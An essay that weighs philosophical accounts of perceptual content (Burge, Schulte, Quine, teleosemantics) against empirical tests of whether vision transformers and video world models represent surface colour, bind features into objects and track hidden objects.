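The first two rows show constancy, since the light halves and the response stays the same. In both cases, the light from A is the brightest light reaching the eye. This relation is a proximal stimulus common to both, though Schulte argues that there is none and that the content must therefore be the white surface. The relation was present every time the mechanism worked properly, just as the white surface was, so the state could be about either. The third row is an illusion only if the state is about the surface.

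Schulte could say that a white surface is a more natural thing to represent than a relation between two patches of light. Balthazar doubts this because some relations, such as being later than something, seem natural. Surface colour also depends on relations, since an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a free one. Reflectance might be simpler to describe, but many physical mechanisms can produce the same reflectance, so it looks more like a list of mechanisms than a single property.

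The point about electrons is not very convincing. Reflectance has many causes, but it plays a single role in explaining what light reaches the eye, which probably makes it natural enough for Schulte's purposes. The problem is that "the brightest light" is simple too.

A neural network computes its response from pixels, so all the images that produce a given response share at least one proximal property, that of producing the response. No constancy test could rule out that the response represents this property. In a large network, however, the property may be so complicated that it can only be stated by writing out the network's weights. Naturalness therefore gives Schulte a better reason to prefer the surface in a large network than in Balthazar's simple animal, provided that the response follows the surface closely.

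### Stability for the sake of action

In a dissertation also titled *Perceptual constancy*, Buccella (2020) argues that perception tracks stable relations, either between things in a scene or between a thing and the perceiver, and that action often needs these relations. Perceivers can find them by moving and noticing what stays the same. She rejects the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that constancy aims at properties such as reflectance or size in centimetres.

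A relation like "the brightest thing in view" would then itself be an object of perception rather than a stand-in for one. This fits how people matched speeds by using size references, and how frogs relied on the usual height of their eyes.

Relations aren't enough for every task, though. A robot that has to fit a cup into a slot 8 cm wide needs the cup's size in centimetres, or at least its size relative to the slot. If the slot is in another room, a relation within the current view isn't enough. Buccella's view also implies that a middling constancy index may mean the system tracks some useful relation very well, rather than the property the tester chose.

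### Can training do the work of natural selection?

Networks have no evolutionary history, so teleosemantics might seem to give their states no content at all. The same problem arises for Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp, because natural selection never shaped its brain. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can gain it as Swampman acts, gets feedback and settles into patterns that work. If learning from feedback can establish functions in this way, training could do the same for a network.

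Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, list three possible sources of an AI system's function: its designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, or the goals of people and the system taken together. They don't choose among these, but the choice can matter a lot. For example, the designers of an image classifier may intend it to recognise stop signs, but training keeps whatever weights make the output match the labels on the training photographs.

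Those weights might respond to something other than stop signs. Cappelen and Dever suppose that a detector responds to some very complicated property of photographs, which they call S. Training ensures only that most photographs labelled as stop signs have S and most others don't. Two networks trained on the same photographs may even come to respond to different properties. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can also break the match between S and stop signs. Cappelen and Dever use this example against people who want to stop talking about content and just treat the detector's output as reliable evidence. Without knowing why S goes with stop signs, nobody can be sure that it will keep doing so.

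The same point creates a distality problem for training. The training objective, or loss, favoured a network's weights because they gave the right answers, which they did by responding to patterns of pixels. As with the toad, selection favoured both the response to the outer object and the response to the pattern that made it possible.

The kind of training still affects how strong the case for distal content is. DeepCC's loss penalised it for following pixel colour, which is a fairly good reason to say that its function is to respond to surfaces. The loss of an encoder like DINO refers to nothing outside the pictures, so the case is weaker, even if the encoder's features track surface colour equally well.

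*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks' accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle unless their internal states corresponded at least roughly to things in the world. But a network can do well on new images by using a property that only images have, such as the grain that helped the lightness network. New pictures from the same ray-tracing program had the same grain, so the network's success with them can be explained without that correspondence.

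Agreement between networks also doesn't show whether they represent the thing or its image. Some researchers argue that large models come to organise their features similarly because they are all approaching the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren reply that similar features might still be about different things. They also cite a 2026 study in which many of the similarities disappeared after correcting for chance matches, which are more common in larger models.

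It may be better to ask what the rest of the system uses a state for. On Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, as Artiga explains it, a state's content is whatever the user of the state has needed in order to succeed. The dragonfly's motor system needs a mosquito to be there, and a mosquito-like pattern of light alone would be no use, so the content is distal. But the motor system needs the mosquito to be nutritious as well as small, so it remains open which of these properties the state represents.

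Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe three ways scientists use the word "representation". It can mean a state that carries information, one that carries useful information in a usable form, or one that the system actually uses. A probe can support the first two claims, and an intervention can support the third. But even evidence that the system uses a state may leave unclear what the state represents. Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have found the states that frogs use to detect prey but still disagree about what those states represent.

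A more basic doubt is whether a network's states represent anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes between why a state represents anything and why it represents one thing rather than another. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains only the second, because it assumes a system that already uses content. If that is right, a network's training history could show what its states represent, assuming they represent something, but not whether they do.

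### One feature under several accounts

Suppose a feature in a network like DeepCC follows an object's surface colour as long as the background is lit like the object. When a yellow lamp lights both a grey vase and the room around it, the feature gives the response for grey. When the tester keeps the yellow light on the vase but changes the room's light to white, the feature gives the response for beige. DeepCC failed in much the same way when it was given the wrong background.

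None of these philosophers discusses this case, but their accounts seem to have the following consequences:

| Account | What the feature represents | Is "beige" a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Representation as information (Baker and colleagues) | Surface colour in ordinary scenes, a relation between the vase's pixels and the room's, and more | No |
| Burge | Surface colour, if the network perceives at all | Yes, an illusion |
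| Schulte | Surface colour, if training can establish functions | Yes |
| Schulte, if Balthazar is right | Either surface colour or the relation in the image, with nothing to settle which | Unsettled |
| Designers' intentions (Cappelen and Dever) | Surface colour | Yes |
| Adams and Maher | Nothing in its own right | Only by our standards |
| Buccella | A stable relation between the vase and its surroundings | Probably not |

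All seven rows are compatible with the same test results. They differ on whether the response to the vase in the white room is an error, and the pixels don't determine that.

The training images matter for the accounts based on function. In DeepCC's training, one lamp lit both the object and the room, so surface colour and the relation between object and background varied together, and the loss did little to favour one over the other. A developer could separate them by adding scenes in which a spotlight falls on the object alone, with the beam visible and the true surface colour as the label. If the network learned to name the surface correctly in those scenes too, its responses would no longer fit the simple relation. They would still fit some more complicated pattern of pixels, but that pattern would be a less natural candidate for the content of the representation.

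These accounts also make content depend on a network's training history. Two networks could happen to end up with identical weights, even though one learned to name surfaces under changing lights and the other learned to judge how an object's colour in the picture compares with its background. They would give the same response to every image, but teleosemantics could assign them different contents. On such a view, a tester who has a model's weights but knows nothing about its training can't establish what its features represent, however many constancy tests the model passes.

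## Whether a passed test shows that the model represents objects

A model could represent surface colour and true size without representing objects. It might represent regions of a scene as "grey" or "8 cm wide" without representing a single cup that has both properties and will still exist in a minute.

### A toy system with constancy but no objects

Suppose an engineer connects four programs to a camera pointed at a billiard table. One reports a ball's surface colour under any lamp, and another reports its diameter at any distance. The other two report its position on the table and its speed in centimetres per second, however the camera moves. All four are always correct, so the system passes tests of colour, size, location and motion constancy. But each program clears its memory after every glimpse, and the programs are not connected to each other.

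Now the camera looks at a red ball lying still, turns away for a minute and turns back:

| What happens in that minute | Change in the readings | Balls the camera has looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | one |
| Someone swaps the ball for an identical one | none | two |
| Someone paints the ball green | red to green | one |
| Someone swaps the ball for a green one | red to green | two |

The readings don't show whether there was one ball or two. A person who turned away couldn't tell either, but a person who kept watching could tell by following the ball. The toy system couldn't follow the ball even if the camera never moved, because it has nothing that links one reading to the next.

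Sometimes the readings contain enough information for a good guess. Suppose the ball is 50 cm from the left cushion and rolling right at 20 cm per second when the camera turns away. Five seconds later, the camera records a ball 150 cm from the cushion, rolling at the same speed. Ignoring friction, that is where the original ball should be (50 + 20 × 5 = 150), so a person would assume it was the same ball. No part of the toy system does this calculation, although the system produces every number in it. A probe trained on both sets of readings could do it instead, as in the size test.

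When one glimpse contains two balls, the system also fails to record which colour goes with which size. For a red 6 cm ball and a green 5 cm ball, the colour program lists red and green, and the size program lists 5 cm and 6 cm. The programs would give the same lists for a green 6 cm ball and a red 5 cm ball.

### What it takes to represent an object

The philosopher W. V. Quine worried about how anyone can tell that a body seen on and off is the same body. According to notes on his work at book excerptise, he pointed out that one body can look different over time and that different bodies can look alike.

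Quine set a demanding standard for representing objects. A child who says "apple" whenever there is some apple around may be using the word as adults use "water", for a stuff found in many places. To talk about apples as separate things, the child has to be able to say "another apple" or "the same apple as before". Quine thought this required linguistic tools including plurals, pronouns, negation and a word for identity. His slogan was "no entity without identity". The toy system clearly does not meet this standard, and neither does any animal without a language.

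Burge replies that Quine asks too much of perception. He holds that a perceptual state has one part that picks out a particular thing and another that attributes a property to it. The abstract of his lecture for the Institut Jean Nicod compares the first part to a demonstrative, a word like "that". An animal could therefore perceive something as "that round thing" without being able to state what makes it the same thing over time.

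Burge distinguishes perceiving an object from having a concept of one. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks we can use concepts with nothing in view, as when we think that cats are mammals, whereas perception is always tied to a particular situation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a jumping spider that scans its surroundings and then takes a complicated but efficient route to its prey. It is natural to think that the spider represents where its prey is, although it presumably has no general thoughts about objects.

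Burge's reply doesn't show that the toy system represents objects. He defines constancy as a capacity to represent "a given particular or attribute" as the same while the stimulation changes, and the toy system has constancy for four attributes but none for particular things. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke goes further and argues that people apprehend objects through a mechanism that begins where perception ends. If she is right, constancy supplies only inputs for representing objects. Burge answers that a single sense clearly perceives objects in some cases, but the reviewer points out that such cases might be rare.

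*Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?* (Lopes, 2023) applies Quine's demand to convolutional networks, which learn by grouping similar inputs and ignoring their differences. Suppose a network receives a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle. The red triangle is like the square in color and like the green triangle in shape, so something has to determine what each of these respects is. If only similarities among earlier examples can determine this, the same question arises about those similarities, and so on without end.

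Lopes concludes that similarity never amounts to sameness, so these networks represent only what Quine called "half-entities", not objects. Lopes proposes combining the network with a symbolic system that has Quine's tools. Lopes doesn't think the tools have to come from a spoken language, because there is evidence that children meet Quine's criteria before they master one.

The regress probably stops sooner than Lopes thinks. A thermometer can sort rooms by temperature without first representing what temperature is, because its construction determines what it responds to. A network's weights could likewise make it respond to redness without first representing what redness is. Lopes's argument is also mainly about concepts, so it doesn't answer Burge's point that perceiving a thing may not require a concept of it.

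### Four further tests

Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, offer criteria that are easier to test. They start from physical cohesion: if someone grabs part of an object and pulls, the rest comes too. They then describe how human vision seems to build up a representation of such a thing:

1. Grouping joins features that probably belong together, such as edges that line up.
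2. Amodal completion fills in the parts that something else hides.
3. The results are proto-objects, tentative groupings that are still tied to positions on the retina.
4. A few of these become object files, which keep information about a thing as it moves and while it is out of sight.

The toy system has none of these. Four kinds of test can look for them, though a system that doesn't represent objects might pass each one by a shortcut:

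| Test | What it adds to constancy | A possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Binding features to one thing | The red and the 6 cm belong to the same ball | Grouping patches that are close together or look alike |
| Separating figure from ground | The ball ends here and the table begins | Responding to any sharp change in colour |
| Tracking through occlusion | The ball that comes out from behind a box is the one that went in | Matching balls by appearance |
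| Predicting that things cohere and persist | A hidden ball still exists and can't pass through a wall | Responding to unusual movement, whether possible or not |

Some effects found in people can help rule out these shortcuts. In the tunnel effect, an object goes behind a screen and comes out a different colour, or even as a different kind of thing, and people may still see it as one object. A model that matched things by appearance would treat it as two objects. People also respond to a partly hidden shape as they do to the complete shape rather than to its visible fragments. A tester could check whether an encoder's features for a half-hidden cup are closer to those for a whole cup or for a cup cut in half.

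*Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tests that researchers use on AI systems. It adds another ability to the list, recognising what an object allows someone to do with it. It also describes experiments in which three-month-old infants treated two touching objects as separate when one moved relative to the other.

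Their main criticism is that benchmarks test these abilities one at a time and so can't detect when a system fails to combine them. Some tests even supply the output of another ability. For example, a tracking test that marks every object's outline in advance can't show whether the system can find the outlines itself.

### Binding in vision transformers

Researchers can test binding in a vision transformer by checking whether its features indicate which patches of a picture belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues trained probes to predict this for pairs of patches from photographs (*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, 2025). The best probe multiplied features of one patch by features of the other, so it could respond to the relation between them. Because most pairs come from different objects, a probe that always predicted "different"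 would be right 72.6% of the time.

| Encoder | Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | matching features of altered views | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | naming what is in a picture | 84.2% |
| CLIP | matching pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | filling in missing pixels | 76.3% |

This is good evidence that DINOv2's features contain information about which patches go together, and that the training matters, since MAE has a similar design. But some of the accuracy may come from easy pairs, because two random patches of the same object are usually close together, and patches of different objects often show different kinds of objects.

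Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested these explanations. In pairs from the same object, the probe correctly answered "same" for 97.5% of pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6% on the largest. The main reason seems to be distance. When Singal compared objects of similar size, the probe's estimate that two patches belonged together still fell as they got farther apart, roughly following this formula:

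P(same) = a × e^(−d / λ) + c

Here d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the estimate falls, and c is the level it approaches at long distances. For DINOv3 on one set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c was about 0.43. The estimate fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

Singal interprets c as a weaker binding signal that doesn't depend on distance. Supporting this interpretation requires a comparison with patches of different objects at the same distance. A probe with no information, trained on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, would give an estimate of about 0.5, so 0.43 alone is not evidence that distant patches are bound together.

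The probe also had more trouble telling apart two objects of the same kind. Its accuracy on these pairs was 12 to 13 points lower than on pairs of different kinds, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance or size. A simple measure of similarity between the patches' features gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. Same-kind pairs matter most for Quine's demand, because a system that merges two apples lying side by side may register only that there is some apple there, as it might register some water. Peters and Kriegeskorte describe this as representing things as stuff.

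Li and colleagues report more encouraging results for identical objects. They made a picture with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat. DINOv2's middle layers tended to separate the individual cars, while its later layers grouped them by kind. In another picture, which had four identical cars, they subtracted one car's features from each of the others', patch by patch. The differences formed a separate cluster for each car.

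These clusters might represent positions instead of cars. Each car was in a different position, and DINOv2's features contain a lot of information about position. Li and colleagues treat any difference due to position as part of the binding signal. To separate the two explanations, a tester could slide one car to a new position over a series of pictures. The cluster should stay the same as the car moves if it represents the car, and change if it represents the position.

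Li and colleagues also tested whether DINOv2 uses the binding signal. When they shuffled it among the patches of an image, a standard measure of how well a newly trained layer could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network did worse on its original training objective. This is some evidence that the signal is useful, though shuffling an equally large, randomly chosen part of the features might do similar damage. The researchers say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks.

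### Hidden objects in video models

Testing whether a model keeps track of objects through time requires video. Most tests of object permanence in video models borrow a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. The researcher shows a model a possible and an impossible video and checks whether its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. *IntPhys 2* (2025) uses this method to test models on the principles that objects persist when hidden, keep their shape, move continuously and stay solid. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), models often performed at chance on it, while people did almost perfectly.

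Models do much better on an older benchmark, IntPhys-2019, but a high score there may not show that a model represents objects. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2, which scored 84.2% in their version of the benchmark. The model has an encoder and a predictor that fills in the features of missing regions. They made videos of a moving ball and, from a certain moment on, withheld the strip it was travelling through. They compared the predictor's output for that strip with the encoder's features for two complete videos, one in which the ball kept going and one in which it vanished.

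For one version of V-JEPA 2, the output was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of scenes at first, but in none 0.27 seconds later. When the ball had stopped before the researchers withheld the strip, the output was closer to the video with the ball in 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible features would have scored 97% to 98%. But when the researchers also withheld 90% of the rest of the video, as in the model's training, this version's output stayed closer to the video with the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

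After a box closed over a ball and moved away, a probe on the encoder's features could tell with 91% to 100% accuracy whether the box held a ball for the next 3.5 seconds. The same probe found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed, so its accuracy doesn't show that it retains information about the ball from one clip to the next.

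Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor to predict a ball in the box with only 3,000 extra steps on videos of containers. Its score in their test rose from at most 5% to 100% for a moving box, and its score on the IntPhys-2019 benchmark rose to 93.3%. However, similar training without containers raised the IntPhys-2019 score to about 94%, and even training on videos in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%. Those random-jump videos would not teach a model that objects persist, so a higher IntPhys-2019 score is weak evidence that a model has learned object permanence.

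They found a different failure in Cosmos, a model that predicts the next part of a video. Cosmos kept track of a ball in a box that stayed still, but when the box moved, it seems to have encoded that there had been a ball somewhere in the scene without connecting it to that box. When the moved box opened, Cosmos gave a much higher probability to a ball appearing if one had gone into the box than if the box had never held one. But the probability was no higher than in videos where the ball had left the picture just as the box closed.

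Prediction error can also depend on something other than whether an event is possible. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) describes a test in which a ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at that height or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and falling further only through the opening. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so a ball that passed through the solid platform produced less error on average than one that landed on it.

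With a single error threshold, Hristov and colleagues could correctly sort 80.7% of the clips with an opening, but only 27.1% of those with a platform. A tester who used only the clips with an opening would have concluded that the model detects impossible events. In a separate experiment with clips from *IntPhys 2*, probes on the model's features could distinguish possible from impossible events 57.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The features therefore contain a little information about whether an event is possible, even though the error is a poor guide to it.

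None of these results shows whether a model keeps track of which hidden object is which. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) include a test of this in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*. Two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and reopen, and a video generator has to show each object in its original box. The task is one of 150 on permanence and solidity that they gave to 14 video generators.

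People compared the resulting videos in pairs, and Zhang and colleagues converted these choices into chess-style ratings. The team's model scored 1,679.5, against 1,723.6 for the two leading commercial systems. On the usual scale, people would prefer a leading system's video to one from the team's model about 56% of the time. These ratings rank the models but don't measure how often each one put the right object in the right box.

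The box task could also test binding and tracking together, which is the kind of combination that Rutar and colleagues want. Suppose a large red ball goes into a box marked with a star and a small green ball goes into a box marked with a moon. After the boxes trade places, the tester compares the model's predictions with three endings:

- Each ball is in its original box. A model that tracks both balls should favour this ending.
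- The balls have changed boxes, so that each colour and size is back where it started. A model that remembers only places should favour this one.
- The star box holds a large green ball and the moon box holds a small red one. A model that keeps track of sizes but has lost their connection to colours would find this as likely as the correct ending.

The tester should vary which ball goes in which box and sometimes leave the boxes where they are, so that a model can't pass by always predicting a large red ball under the star.

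### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to assume that our own words for objects apply to a model's responses. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) draws on the infant method to test V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, and claims understanding in its title. The later experiments don't refute its scores, but they weaken the case that such scores show understanding. V-JEPA 2 did better on a similar benchmark after training on objects that jumped about at random, and its error was sometimes lower for the impossible event. It is safer to say that such a score shows higher prediction error for the impossible videos in that set.

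Researchers often call prediction error "surprise", which can lead to the same mistake. An infant who stares at an empty box may have expected a toy, but a model's prediction error can also be high because of an unusual movement. In another experiment, Hristov and colleagues found that repeating a single frame, so that nothing happened, often produced more error than the original video.

The opposite mistake is to deny that a model represents things at all because it lacks our concepts. Lopes comes close to this by arguing that neural networks, however deep or accurate, can't be said to recognise objects as such. A network could follow the marked boxes perfectly, keep identical cars apart and pass every other test described here without changing Lopes's verdict. Lopes may be right about what thinking with concepts requires. But if "half-entities" is the only description available, it hides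 a real difference between models. DINOv2's features reveal a good deal about which nearby patches belong together, while MAE's reveal very little.
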